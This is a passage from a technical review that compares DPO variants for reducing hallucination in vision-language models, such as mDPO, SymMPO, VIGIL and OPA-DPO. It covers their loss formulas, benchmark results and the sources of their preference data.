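With the default $\delta=0$ and $\beta=0.1$, the anchor adds 0.598 when the chosen answer's log-ratio is +2 and 0.744 when it is −1, so the two totals are 1.072 and 1.218. Training now favours the solution that made the chosen answer more likely. The anchor pulls the chosen answer's probability upwards, more strongly when that probability is lower, but the other terms can still outweigh this pull. It therefore doesn't guarantee a positive reward, though the paper describes it as forcing one.

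The full mDPO loss is the sum of the DPO loss, the image preference term and the anchor, with equal weights. Adding more anchors to push down the rejected answer or the damaged image brought no clear improvement.

### Results for mDPO

Wang and colleagues compared DPO and mDPO on Bunny and LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the same 10,000 pairs and training settings. All the numbers are percentages except the MMHal-Bench rating.

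| Model | MMHal-Bench rating | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, answers with a hallucination | AMBER, absent share of named objects | AMBER, answers with a hallucination | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 | 9.8 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| with DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 | 7.9 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| with mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 | 4.9 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 57 | 54.7 | 7.4 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
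| with DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 | 6.5 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| with mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 4.4 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

Ordinary DPO had mixed effects, while mDPO lowered every hallucination rate in the table for both models. But Bunny's coverage fell from 75.6% to 67.4%, so its descriptions left out more of what the images showed.

A rough calculation suggests that naming fewer objects explains little of Bunny's improvement. If errors on different objects were independent, its results would fit descriptions that named about ten objects each before training and about nine and a half after mDPO. At the original error rate, that reduction would have lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 65% to about 62%, but the share fell to 38%. The effect could be larger if the objects that Bunny stopped naming were mostly doubtful ones, because leaving those out lowers both the error rate and coverage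 without any improvement in recognising objects. LLaVA's results are less open to this objection, because its coverage rose slightly compared with the untrained model while its hallucination rate fell.

The gains on MMHal-Bench were uneven. The benchmark has twelve questions of each type, and one type contains a false premise, such as a question about an object that is not in the picture. On these twelve questions, Bunny's average rating was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. These questions account for about half of mDPO's overall lead over DPO. Ratings for questions about attributes fell from 3.92 to 3.25 with DPO and to 3.08 with mDPO. A model that checks the image would do better on false premises, but so would a model that had only become more willing to contradict the question.

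Wang and colleagues also asked experts to compare the answers of the two trained versions of Bunny on MMHal-Bench. The experts judged the mDPO answer at least as good in 89% of cases and the DPO answer better in the other 11%. The 89% includes ties, so we can't tell from it how often the experts preferred the mDPO answer.

Removing the added terms one at a time showed that the image preference term reduced hallucination more than the anchor did. On Object HalBench, 44.3% of Bunny's descriptions contained hallucinations with DPO alone, 40.3% with only the anchor added, 34.3% with only the image preference term added, and 27.0% with both. Training can lower the image preference term by making the answer less likely with both images, as long as its likelihood drops further with the damaged one. The anchor discourages this, which may be why adding both terms works better than adding either alone.

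### Choosing the wrong image

The image preference term works better when the wrong image resembles the right one. When Wang and colleagues replaced the small crop with an unrelated photograph, the share of Bunny's Object HalBench descriptions containing a hallucination rose from 27.0% to 40.7%. An unrelated photograph differs from the original in almost every respect, so the model can tell them apart without learning to check the details in the answer.

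Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, found the same pattern with LLaVA-1.6-7B, which they trained on about 5,000 pairs from the RLHF-V data. Their default wrong image is the original with random noise added in 500 small steps. With it, 4.9% of Object HalBench descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with 5.8% for a crop, 7.8% for a rotated image, 9.4% for a black one and 10.9% for an unrelated one. The rate was 9.2% without any image preference term, so the black and unrelated images did not help. The amount of noise also mattered, because an image with too little noise still supports the answer and one with too much is as easy to recognise as a black image.

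CHiP also gives extra weight to the passages where the chosen and rejected answers differ, and adds a term that works token by token. With ordinary DPO, 11.0% of descriptions contained a hallucination. Adding only the image preference term lowered this to 9.8%, adding only the finer text terms lowered it to 9.2%, and adding both lowered it to 4.9%. Training thus seems to reduce hallucination most when it both targets the wrong words and makes the model use the image. On AMBER, coverage fell from 61.0% with DPO to 57.8% with CHiP.

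In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to make wrong images that differ from the originals in one detail, such as the colour of an object or whether it is present. They also rewrote the answer to match each edited image. They compared these pairs with pairs whose wrong images came from a text-to-image generator, which tends to change the background and style as well. Five existing methods, including DPO and mDPO, scored higher with the edited pairs. mDPO's average score across five benchmarks rose by 0.38 points with one base model and 0.54 with another.

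### The partition function no longer cancels

In the derivation of DPO, the term $\beta\log Z(m,x)$ dropped out because both answers belonged to the same image and question. In the image preference term, the images differ. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that mDPO and similar methods nevertheless leave the two $Z$s out. The difference between the rewards is really

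$$r(m_w,x,y)-r(m_l,x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid m_w,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m_w,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid m_l,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m_l,x)}+\beta\log\frac{Z(m_w,x)}{Z(m_l,x)}$$

A small example shows the size of the error. Suppose that $\beta=1$, only two answers are possible, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50% with either image. With the right image, the first answer has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of 0. With the wrong image, both rewards are 0.

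For the right image, $Z=0.5e^1+0.5e^0\approx1.86$. The best model gives the first answer a probability of $0.5e/1.86\approx73\%$, so that answer's log-ratio is $\log(0.731/0.5)\approx0.38$. For the wrong image, $Z=1$, the best model keeps both answers at 50%, and the log-ratio is 0. The first answer's reward differs by 1 between the two images, but its log-ratio differs by only 0.38. The remaining 0.62 is $\log 1.86$, the difference between the two values of $\log Z$.

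Treating the log-ratio gap as the reward gap can therefore distort the model. If training widened the gap to 1 while the first answer's probability stayed at 73% with the right image, that probability would have to fall to 27% with the wrong one. The model would then prefer the second answer for the wrong image, even though both answers are equally good for it.

In actual training, however, the right image is always the preferred one, so the loss keeps widening the gap with or without the correction. Liu and colleagues show in an appendix that the missing term does not depend on the parameters being trained. It affects how strongly each pair changes the model, but not the direction of the change. In the example, that strength would start at 0.35 with the correction and 0.5 without it. Leaving out the $Z$s therefore gives some pairs too much weight and others too little, which is a milder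 fault than changing the model in the wrong direction.

### SymMPO's symmetric comparison

Liu and colleagues' own method, SymMPO, avoids the problem by comparing two answers for each image. It takes an image $m$ with a good answer $y$ and a similar image $m'$ with a good answer $y'$ to the same question. Each answer is the chosen one for its own image and the rejected one for the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sym}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,x,y)-\hat r(m,x,y')\big)-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m',x,y')-\hat r(m',x,y)\big)$$

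Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. Each bracket contains only one image, so its $Z$s cancel.

The symmetric loss also prevents the text-only shortcut. If training changed the model's preferences based only on the words, favouring $y$ over $y'$ would lower the first term but raise the second, and the total could not fall below its starting value of $2\times0.693=1.386$. The loss can fall below that value only if the model's preference between the answers changes with the image.

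The full method also includes the DPO loss, an anchor for each good answer and a small penalty that keeps the two margins similar. To find $m'$, Liu and colleagues chose the most similar image in the data, as measured by CLIP. They trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on data from the same 21,400 images and questions. All the results are percentages.

| Model and method | HallusionBench accuracy | Object HalBench, answers with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER yes/no accuracy |
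|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, DPO | 40.2 | 12.9 | 49.0 | 71.3 |
| 7B, mDPO | 42.8 | 19.9 | 50.0 | 80.6 |
| 7B, SymMPO | 44.3 | 19.5 | 42.7 | 82.6 |
| 13B, DPO | 39.5 | 15.4 | 45.8 | 69.2 |
| 13B, mDPO | 39.9 | 20.9 | 43.8 | 83.8 |
| 13B, SymMPO | 44.6 | 20.4 | 39.6 | 84.9 |

The largest differences on AMBER are between ordinary DPO and the two methods that compare images. mDPO gained 9 points over DPO with the smaller model and almost 15 with the larger one, while SymMPO added only 1 or 2 more. SymMPO's lead on MMHal-Bench is harder to interpret. Dropping its penalty on unequal margins, which has a weight of only 0.0001, raised the smaller model's hallucination rate from 42.7% to 54.2%, but dropping the symmetric loss raised it only to 50.0%. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the test has only 96 questions.

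On Object HalBench, ordinary DPO did better than either alternative. Liu and colleagues suggest that their training data contained errors about fine visual details, which would matter most in long descriptions. But DPO learned from some of the same data, so this would explain the result only if the image comparisons made the errors more harmful. The table also doesn't report how much of each image the descriptions covered, so DPO's may have contained fewer hallucinations because they mentioned less. DPO's hallucination rate of 12.9% is still far below mDPO's 35.7% in the 2024 experiments with LLaVA-1.5-7B, so on this benchmark the training data probably mattered more than the choice of loss.

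### Does the correction matter in practice?

SymMPO removes the $Z$ problem, but it also gives the model a good answer for the second image, so either change could explain why it outperforms mDPO. Deng and colleagues retrained both methods on two base models, with generated and with edited wrong images. They left out SymMPO's ordinary DPO term because it needs additional rejected answers. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks.

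| Base model and wrong images | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, generated | 60.32 | 61.64 | 61.50 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | 60.40 | 62.02 | 62.11 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, generated | 64.97 | 65.70 | 65.88 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, edited | 66.08 | 66.24 | 66.13 |

mDPO and SymMPO each won twice, and their scores never differed by more than 0.18 points. If the missing $Z$s did serious harm, SymMPO should have a consistent lead.

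There is also a mathematical reason to expect similar results. The two margins in SymMPO's loss add up to

$$\big[\hat r(m,x,y)-\hat r(m',x,y)\big]+\big[\hat r(m',x,y')-\hat r(m,x,y')\big]$$

These are the margins of mDPO's image preference term, applied to each of the two answers. The $Z$s cancel in this sum, though not in either bracket alone, so training that raises one pair of margins must raise the total of the other.

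Deng and colleagues think the correction matters, and they tested it by training one model with only the image preference loss and another with only the ordinary DPO loss. The image preference model scored 1.97 points lower with generated images and 0.56 lower with edited ones. But its training also never included comparing a good answer with a bad one, so the missing $Z$s may not be the cause of the lower scores.

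The paper's own solution, IC-VCO, puts both images into the same prompt and tells the model which one to answer about. The two answers then share the same context, so their $Z$s cancel. The method also trains on single images, because users normally supply only one. It beat the best of the other methods by 1.19 and 1.24 points on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and by 0.26 and 0.48 on LLaVA-OneVision. Having both images in the prompt may itself help the model tell them apart, so this lead isn't clear evidence for the correction either. The anchor has stronger support. Removing it from IC-VCO lowered the score from 63.35 to 61.15, the largest drop in the paper's component tests.

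### Blocking attention to the image

A crop or a noisy copy is still an image, but an unusual one, so the model might learn to recognise the damage. VIGIL, the method in *Staying VIGILant* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), instead runs the same image and answer through the model twice. In the first pass, the text can draw on the image as usual. In the second, a mask blocks attention from every text position to every image position in every layer of the language model. The encoder still processes the image, but no information from it can reach the answer.

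VIGIL's additional loss has the same form as mDPO's image preference term, with this "blind" state, written $\varnothing$, in place of the damaged image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{blind}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid\varnothing,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid\varnothing,x)}\right)$$

The reference model gets the same mask as the model in training. The loss penalises answers that remain just as likely when the text has no access to the image. Liu and colleagues' objection also applies here, because $Z$ differs depending on whether the text has access to the image.

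Not every answer should depend on the image, so Xiao and colleagues reduce the weight of this loss for pairs that already show a large gap between the two states:

$$\alpha=1-\tanh\big|\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid\varnothing,x)\big|$$

The weight is 1 when the gap is zero, 0.54 when it is 0.5 and 0.04 when it is 2. The rule is crude because an answer that can be determined from the text alone has a small gap and so gets the full penalty. VIGIL also trains with rejected answers that contain plausible but invented details.

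The experiments used 120,000 preference pairs and newer models than the mDPO work. On the adversarial part of POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an F1 of 80.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 82.8% with DPO and 86.9% with VIGIL. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the largest model tested, F1 was 84.5% with DPO and 5.3 points higher with VIGIL. For InternVL2.5-26B, F1 rose from 85.5% with DPO to 89.4% with VIGIL, and the share of AMBER answers with a hallucination fell from 29.8% to 22.3%. These gains suggest that newer and larger models also rely too much on the text, as small models from 2023 and 2024 did.

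Some of the paper's other numbers should be read with caution. The adversarial POPE scores for LLaVA-OneVision-7B are identical to those for Qwen2.5-VL-7B for all four training methods that the paper reports for both. Two different models are unlikely to match so exactly, so one set may be a copying error. The MMHal-Bench results are also unclear. In the main table, higher numbers are better, but an appendix lists some of the same numbers as if lower were better. Another table has a column of "hallucination rates" between 2.15 and 2.78, which look more like ratings out of 6.

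In component tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the blind comparison lowered F1 on the random part of POPE from 88.5% to 85.3%, slightly below ordinary DPO's 86.2%. Xiao and colleagues also compared ways of hiding the image, and the attention mask scored highest. On adversarial POPE, it reached 86.9%, compared with 85.9% for a shuffled image, 85.6% for a blurred one and 84.7% for a black one. This fits the idea that when the image is altered, the model can learn to react to the alteration itself.

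The paper also measures dependence on the image more directly, using questions for which the image matters most. The average gap between the two log-probabilities was 1.2 after supervised fine-tuning, 2.1 after DPO and 7.2 after VIGIL. VIGIL trains the model to widen this gap, so the result mainly confirms that the training worked as intended. The 7.2 is puzzling, though, because the weight $\alpha$ is close to zero for any gap above 2. The reported gap and the gap used to compute $\alpha$ may be on different scales.

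Two other results are more informative because VIGIL does not train for them directly. When Xiao and colleagues sorted POPE questions by how much the answers depended on the image, VIGIL beat DPO by 0.7 points on the least dependent questions and 9.3 points on the most dependent. They also asked the models to locate an object from a description, without training them on locations. Accuracy was 45.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 44.8% after DPO and 49.5% after VIGIL.

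Penalising confident answers given without an image could make the model worse at text-only questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed little sign of this. Its score fell from 74.8% to 74.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 91.3% to 91.1% on a set of school mathematics problems.

### Removing an object from the picture

A simple way to test whether a model uses the image is to remove an object and see whether the model still mentions it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, used an object detector to find and mask objects in photographs from COCO. They kept about 800 images for which several models still named the missing object in at least half of their descriptions. The missing object was typically one that the rest of the scene makes seem likely, such as a sink in a bathroom, a boat by the water or a train on a railway line.

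LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly said "yes" to 52.2% of direct questions about the missing objects and named them in 68.6% of its descriptions. With mDPO, the rates were 50.7% and 53.2%. The image preference term may therefore have made the model's descriptions more faithful while hardly changing its answers to direct questions. The 13-billion-parameter version improved on both, from 69.5% to 45.6% on the questions and from 67.9% to 48.3% in descriptions. But a version trained with ordinary DPO on other data had rates of 46.2% and 35.0%, so an image preference term isn't the only way to reduce these errors.

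Yang and colleagues also argue that the image preference term has a built-in drawback, because it makes the whole chosen answer less likely with the wrong image, including the parts that are still true. Suppose the answer is "Two people load a suitcase into a black car", and the crop cuts off the people but leaves the car. The model should become less likely to mention the people, but becoming less likely to mention the car can also reduce the loss. They expect this to produce shorter and more cautious descriptions, which would fit the lower coverage of Bunny and CHiP. They also report that LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, fell from 58.2% before preference training to 47.3% with mDPO.

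To test whether an image preference term reduces accuracy, they added one to SENTINEL, an existing DPO method that compares single sentences. The wrong images were photographs with one object masked. The rate at which the model's descriptions named objects that weren't in the image fell from 38.8% to 8.6%, but accuracy on VQAv2, a general test of image questions, fell from 78.4% to 77.0%. This loss was much smaller than mDPO's on TextVQA, possibly because masking one object means less of the answer is wrongly penalised.

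Their main method, HII-DPO, uses the ordinary DPO loss with no image preference term, but trains on images with objects masked out. The rejected sentence names an absent object, often one the scene suggests, and the chosen sentence describes only what is there. On the missing-object test, LLaVA-1.5-7B's error rates fell to 28.1% for direct questions and 18.8% for descriptions, while its TextVQA accuracy stayed at 58.2%. The test favours this method because the training and test images came from the same masking procedure. If the masks are visible, the model may partly have learned to treat them as a sign that something is missing. Still, the result suggests that ordinary DPO can teach a model to rely more on the image if the preference pairs make the language prior a poor guide to the right answer.

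## Where do the preference pairs come from, and does a reward model return through them?

The DPO loss treats every label as correct, so the model trains on any labelling mistakes. Sources of pairs also differ in who wrote the two answers, which affects what a model can learn from them.

The table gives made-up examples of the preference pairs that five sources might produce for the earlier photograph of the underground car park. In these examples, the model in training is asked "What is happening in this picture?" and answers, "Two people load a suitcase into a black car while a dog waits on the back seat," although the picture shows no dog.

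| Source | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V: a person corrects the wrong segment | Two people load a suitcase into a black car while a backpack stands on the ground. | Two people load a suitcase into a black car while a dog waits on the back seat. |
| VLFeedback: a stronger model ranks answers from several models | In an underground car park, travellers are packing suitcases and backpacks into a black SUV. | This looks like a family leaving for a holiday with their dog. |
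| POVID: a stronger model writes errors into an existing answer | Two people load a suitcase into a black car. | Two people load a suitcase into a red car beside a bicycle. |
| BDHS: the model completes an existing answer with the image hidden | Two people load a suitcase into a black car. | Two people load a suitcase into the boot of a taxi. |
| RLAIF-V: another model checks the claims in the model's own answers | Two people put luggage into a car. | Two people load a suitcase into a black car while a dog waits on the back seat. |

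### How the five sources work

For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues collected answers to 1,400 prompts from a multimodal model called Muffin, and annotators rewrote only the wrong segments. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrections. The researchers preferred corrections to rankings because two long answers often have different merits and faults, which makes them hard to rank. A ranking also doesn't show which words made the difference. According to Amirloo and colleagues, a later public version has 5,700 pairs and more varied answers.

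RLHF-V also changes the DPO loss so that the corrected words count for more. It replaces the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average over its tokens:

$$\log\pi(y\mid m,x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\in u}\log p_i+\gamma\sum_{i\in c}\log p_i\Big],\qquad N=|u|+\gamma|c|$$

Here $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $c$ is the set of corrected ones, and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the tokens before it. The weight $\gamma$ is greater than 1. In an answer with 60 unchanged and 4 corrected tokens, a plain average would give the corrections 6% of the weight. With $\gamma=5$ they get 20/80, or 25%. Dividing by $N$ keeps longer answers from getting larger scores.

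VLFeedback, the dataset behind Silkie, has 80,000 prompts from nine datasets, with four answers to each from a pool of 12 models. GPT-4V graded the answers, and about 37% of them were its own, so it was often grading its own output. In the RLHF-V experiments, human raters found hallucinations in 45.9% of GPT-4V's answers. That isn't its error rate as a judge, but a model that misreads an image may well give a high grade to an answer that contains the same mistake.

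POVID takes 17,000 question-and-answer examples from LLaVA's training data and uses the existing answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4V then adds errors to them to make the rejected ones, such as a wrong colour in a description or a conclusion based on an invented detail, so nobody has to rank the answers. The chosen answers are the weak point, because a text-only GPT-4 wrote them without access to the images.

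Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS), which Amirloo and colleagues developed, needs neither annotators nor a stronger model. It uses an existing answer as the chosen one, and the model being trained writes the rejected one with about 99% of the image tokens masked. The procedure cuts off each sentence of the chosen answer at a random point and has the model complete it. The model completes each sentence from the original preceding text, so errors don't accumulate. If the result is too close in meaning to the original, the model tries again, up to a fixed limit. The researchers also tried noisy images instead of the mask, but the model then tended to write about the blur.

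In RLAIF-V (2024), both answers come from the model in training. Another model judges each statement separately, and these judgements add up to a score for the whole answer. The answer with fewer errors becomes the chosen one, but Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that it can still contain some. If the chosen answer invents a handbag and the rejected one invents a dog and a bicycle, training makes the model more likely to mention the handbag. Yang and colleagues list 16,000 samples in the RLAIF-V data, while Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) list 33,800 prompts in *LLaVA-Critic*.

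### Which differences between the answers help

These datasets differ in their prompts, answers and size, so comparing them directly doesn't show which difference matters. Amirloo and colleagues therefore varied one part at a time. They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with DPO on sets of 5,000 pairs drawn from VLFeedback. In all but one set, they replaced the rejected answer with a copy of the chosen one to which GPT-4 had added realistic errors. The table includes LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild, which tests open-ended conversation about images.

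| Pairs used for training | MMHALBench-V rating | LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.85 | 86.40 |
| VLFeedback with its original rejected answers | 3.00 | 83.10 | 86.31 |
| With written-in errors | 3.33 | 86.65 | 85.59 |
| With written-in errors, prompts from LLaVA's training data | 2.96 | 86.55 | 87.63 |
| The same, chosen answers only from GPT-4V | 3.02 | 86.77 | 86.78 |
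| The same, chosen answers only from LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.01 | 88.64 | 87.52 |

On LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild, all four sets with written-in errors beat the original pairs by about 3.5 to 5.5 points. The evidence on hallucination is weaker, because the benchmark is small and only one of the four sets improved the hallucination rating. That set, which changed only the rejected answers, raised it from 3.00 to 3.33.

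Small differences between the paired answers plausibly help because answers from different models also differ in style, which DPO may learn instead of accuracy. When two answers differ only in the colour of a car, most of the training signal concerns the colour.

The last two rows test whether DPO works by passing on a stronger model's knowledge. If it did, training on chosen answers from GPT-4V should have worked better than training on answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is weaker than the model being trained. The GPT-4V answers led to slightly worse results on two of the three tests and about the same on the third. But GPT-4V still played a part as a judge, because the researchers used only the LLaVA answers that it had ranked best for their prompts.

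BDHS also produces the rejected answers without a stronger model. On 5,000 POVID prompts with the same chosen answers, rejected answers with errors written in by GPT-4V gave an MMHALBench-V rating of 2.93, while BDHS gave 2.71, slightly below the untrained model. When the model wrote new BDHS answers as it changed during training, the rating was 2.99. BDHS did better on LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild (86.33 against 81.89), and its descriptions mentioned more of the objects in the images (75.6% against 71.8%). The BDHS errors were roughly as useful as GPT-4V's, but the gain on hallucination depended on generating new ones during training.

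Edited answers carry their own risk. Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models based on LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same datasets. The one trained on POVID preferred the chosen answer in 99% of new POVID pairs but in only 24% of RLHF-V pairs, where guessing would give 50%. One trained on RLHF-V scored 86% on RLHF-V pairs and 12% on POVID pairs. The edited answer is the rejected one in POVID and the chosen one in RLHF-V, so the researchers suspect that the reward models learned to recognise editing. DPO could learn the same shortcut from these pairs, though the experiment didn't test that.

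### Answers the model would almost never give

A corrected answer can be right but still hard for the model to learn. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can hardly learn from chosen answers that are not on-policy. On-policy data usually means answers sampled from the model being trained, but they include any answer to which the reference model gives a reasonable probability.

Their argument starts from the KL penalty, which contains the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This logarithm grows without limit as the reference model's probability approaches zero. In closed form, the best model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. Suppose that answers are single words, the right word has a reward 0.5 higher than every other word, and $\beta=0.1$. The right word's probability then grows by a factor of $e^5\approx148$ relative to every other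 word's. If the reference model gave the right word a 10% probability, the best model gives it 94%. If the reference model gave it one in a million, the best model gives it only about one in 7,000, and users will practically never see it.

The DPO loss has the same limitation because it depends on probability ratios. Raising the chosen word's probability from one in a million to one in 7,000 lowers the loss exactly as much as raising it from 0.5% to 74%. As the ratio grows, the pair has less effect on training, even if the model still doesn't give the right answer.

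Yang and colleagues go too far in concluding that such answers can "never" be learned. A language model assigns every word some probability, so the penalty is steep but finite. A fixed probability threshold for whole answers can't separate the two groups either. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$, even though the model might have written it itself. The argument works better for individual words to which the model assigns a very low probability in context. A correction can contain just a few such words, but they may be the words that matter.

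Rejected answers can be off-policy too. If GPT-4V adds a nonexistent bicycle to an answer, but the model in training would never have made that error, making the error less likely achieves little and leaves the model's own habitual errors in place.

### Fine-tuning first

The method that Yang and colleagues propose, On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), makes the corrections likely before DPO begins:

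1. The model answers the prompts.
2. GPT-4V rates each sentence for hallucination and corrects the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model to imitate both the corrected answers and the dataset's own reference answers.
4. The fine-tuned model becomes the starting point and the reference model for DPO, with the original answers as the rejected ones.

The DPO stage also includes an image preference term and an anchor, both adapted from mDPO, and gives more weight to the sentences that GPT-4V rated as worse. The training used 4,800 samples. These are the results on AMBER for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent.

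| Training | Answers with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 |

Fine-tuning and DPO each cut the hallucination rate by about a third on their own, and together they cut it by two thirds. Adding fine-tuning to DPO didn't change coverage, so the further drop in hallucination didn't come from mentioning fewer objects. For the 13-billion-parameter model, adding fine-tuning lowered the rate from 27.5% to 12.8%, with a small loss of coverage.

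Yang and colleagues also measured the probabilities the models assigned to 200 heavily corrected answers. DPO alone barely changed these probabilities. On the same answers, the average KL divergence from the original 7-billion-parameter model was 0.039 per token after DPO alone and 0.276 after fine-tuning alone. These results fit their explanation, because supervised fine-tuning has no KL penalty, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the DPO-only training was too weak. Fine-tuning used a peak learning rate 20 times that of the DPO stage, and $\beta$ stayed at 0.1. Runs with a smaller $\beta$ or more DPO training would have helped distinguish these explanations.

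Compared with RLAIF-V, whose pairs are on-policy without any fine-tuning, OPA-DPO had a lower hallucination rate on AMBER (11.6% against 16.2%) but a higher one on MMHal-Bench (45% against 38%). The two methods aren't independent, because OPA-DPO's prompts and reference answers came from the RLAIF-V dataset.

### Learning from the model's own answers

In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (December 2025), Yu, Xu and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt from LLaVA-1.5-7B and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each contained a hallucination. They used the answer with the lowest probability as the chosen one and the answer with the highest as the rejected one. They dropped any prompt whose five answers all fell on the same side of 50%, so the classifier judged every chosen answer more likely than not to be free of hallucinations.

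The comparison version kept the model's own rejected answers but replaced the chosen ones with the datasets' reference answers. Both versions used ordinary DPO and started from a model that had already had one round of off-policy training.

| Chosen answers | Object HalBench, answers with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 13.7% | 34% |
| Reference answers | 24.3% | 48% |
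| The model's own, without dropping prompts | 19.0% | 65% |

The model learned more from its own good answers than from the reference answers. Reference answers may also differ in style and length, so probability under the model may not be the only thing that changed. The last row shows that on-policy data also need careful labelling. Without the filter, some chosen answers contained hallucinations, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was higher than the untrained model's 61%, despite nearly twice as much data.

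Sampling preference pairs from the model being trained can only help if some of its answers are good. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-OneVision-7B answer each question up to eight times and ranked the answers with reward models. DPO on these pairs improved the model far less than DPO on human-ranked answers from other models. For some difficult multiple-choice questions, all eight answers were wrong, leaving no correct answer to use as the preferred one.

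The off-policy answers were more useful here, which seems to contradict the on-policy argument. But the human-ranked pairs had both better labels and answers from much stronger models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B. The tasks also differed. A model that invents a dog in one description may leave it out of the next, so sampling can find a better answer. But if a model can't read a chart, it may never produce the right figure, and the answer has to come from another source.

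### A reward model that weights the pairs

The MM-RLHF dataset shows how much work human labelling takes. More than 50 annotators worked for two months to produce over 120,000 ranked pairs from about 30,000 questions. Image questions that needed long answers took them more than eight minutes each on average, or almost 1,300 hours for all 9,575. If all the answers to a question were poor, annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were good, they deliberately added errors to one.

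Zhang and colleagues then trained a reward model on these labels and used it in a version of DPO called MM-DPO. People still decide which answer is the chosen one. The reward model determines how much the pair counts, by changing $\beta$:

$$\beta(\delta)=\beta_0\big(1+w\,(1-e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and $w$ and $k$ are settings. With $\beta_0=0.1$, $w=0.5$ and $k=1$, a pair with $\delta=0$ has a $\beta$ of 0.1, while one with $\delta=2$ has a $\beta$ of 0.143. The second pair therefore has 43% more weight in the gradient at the start of training. That weight also falls sooner, because a larger $\beta$ turns the same log-ratios into a wider margin.

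The answers are fixed, so developers could calculate all the scores in advance and switch the reward model off before training. Its scores would still be part of the loss. On 170 held-out pairs, its ranking matched the human ranking for 85% of pairs overall but only 66% of those about safety. Such errors can give a correctly labelled pair too little weight, though they can't reverse the human label.

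It isn't clear that confident pairs deserve the most weight. Yu, Xu and colleagues weight each pair by the margin between its implicit rewards, which reflects what the model in training has already learned. Pairs with a margin of zero get full weight, and the weight falls towards half as the margin grows in either direction. This weighting lowered the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 34% to 30%, a difference of about four answers.

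### A hallucination metric as the judge

Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, replace the judge with a formula. Their method, CHAIR-DPO, samples two answers from the model and runs an object detector on the image. Treating the detector's list as the truth, it calculates $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$, the share of objects named in each answer that are absent from the image. The answer with the lower share becomes the chosen response. The researchers discarded ties, which removed nearly 90% of the data and left 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

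In the car park example, a caption without the dog would rank above the same caption with it. But if the detector had missed the suitcase, a caption that correctly mentioned the suitcase would rank below one that didn't. The labels also cover only COCO's 80 kinds of object.

CHAIR favours short answers, so an answer that names nine real objects and one invented one loses to an answer that names only a car. On AMBER, CHAIR-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of answers with a hallucination from 35.0% to 14.7%, but coverage also fell, from 51.7% to 46.6%. With a larger $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, the share of answers with a hallucination was 18.4% and coverage was 48.7%. All three hallucination benchmarks in the paper use CHAIR or a close relative of it, so they partly measure what the training optimised. AMBER, which has a wider set of labels, is the most independent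 of the three.

### A critic that scores candidates

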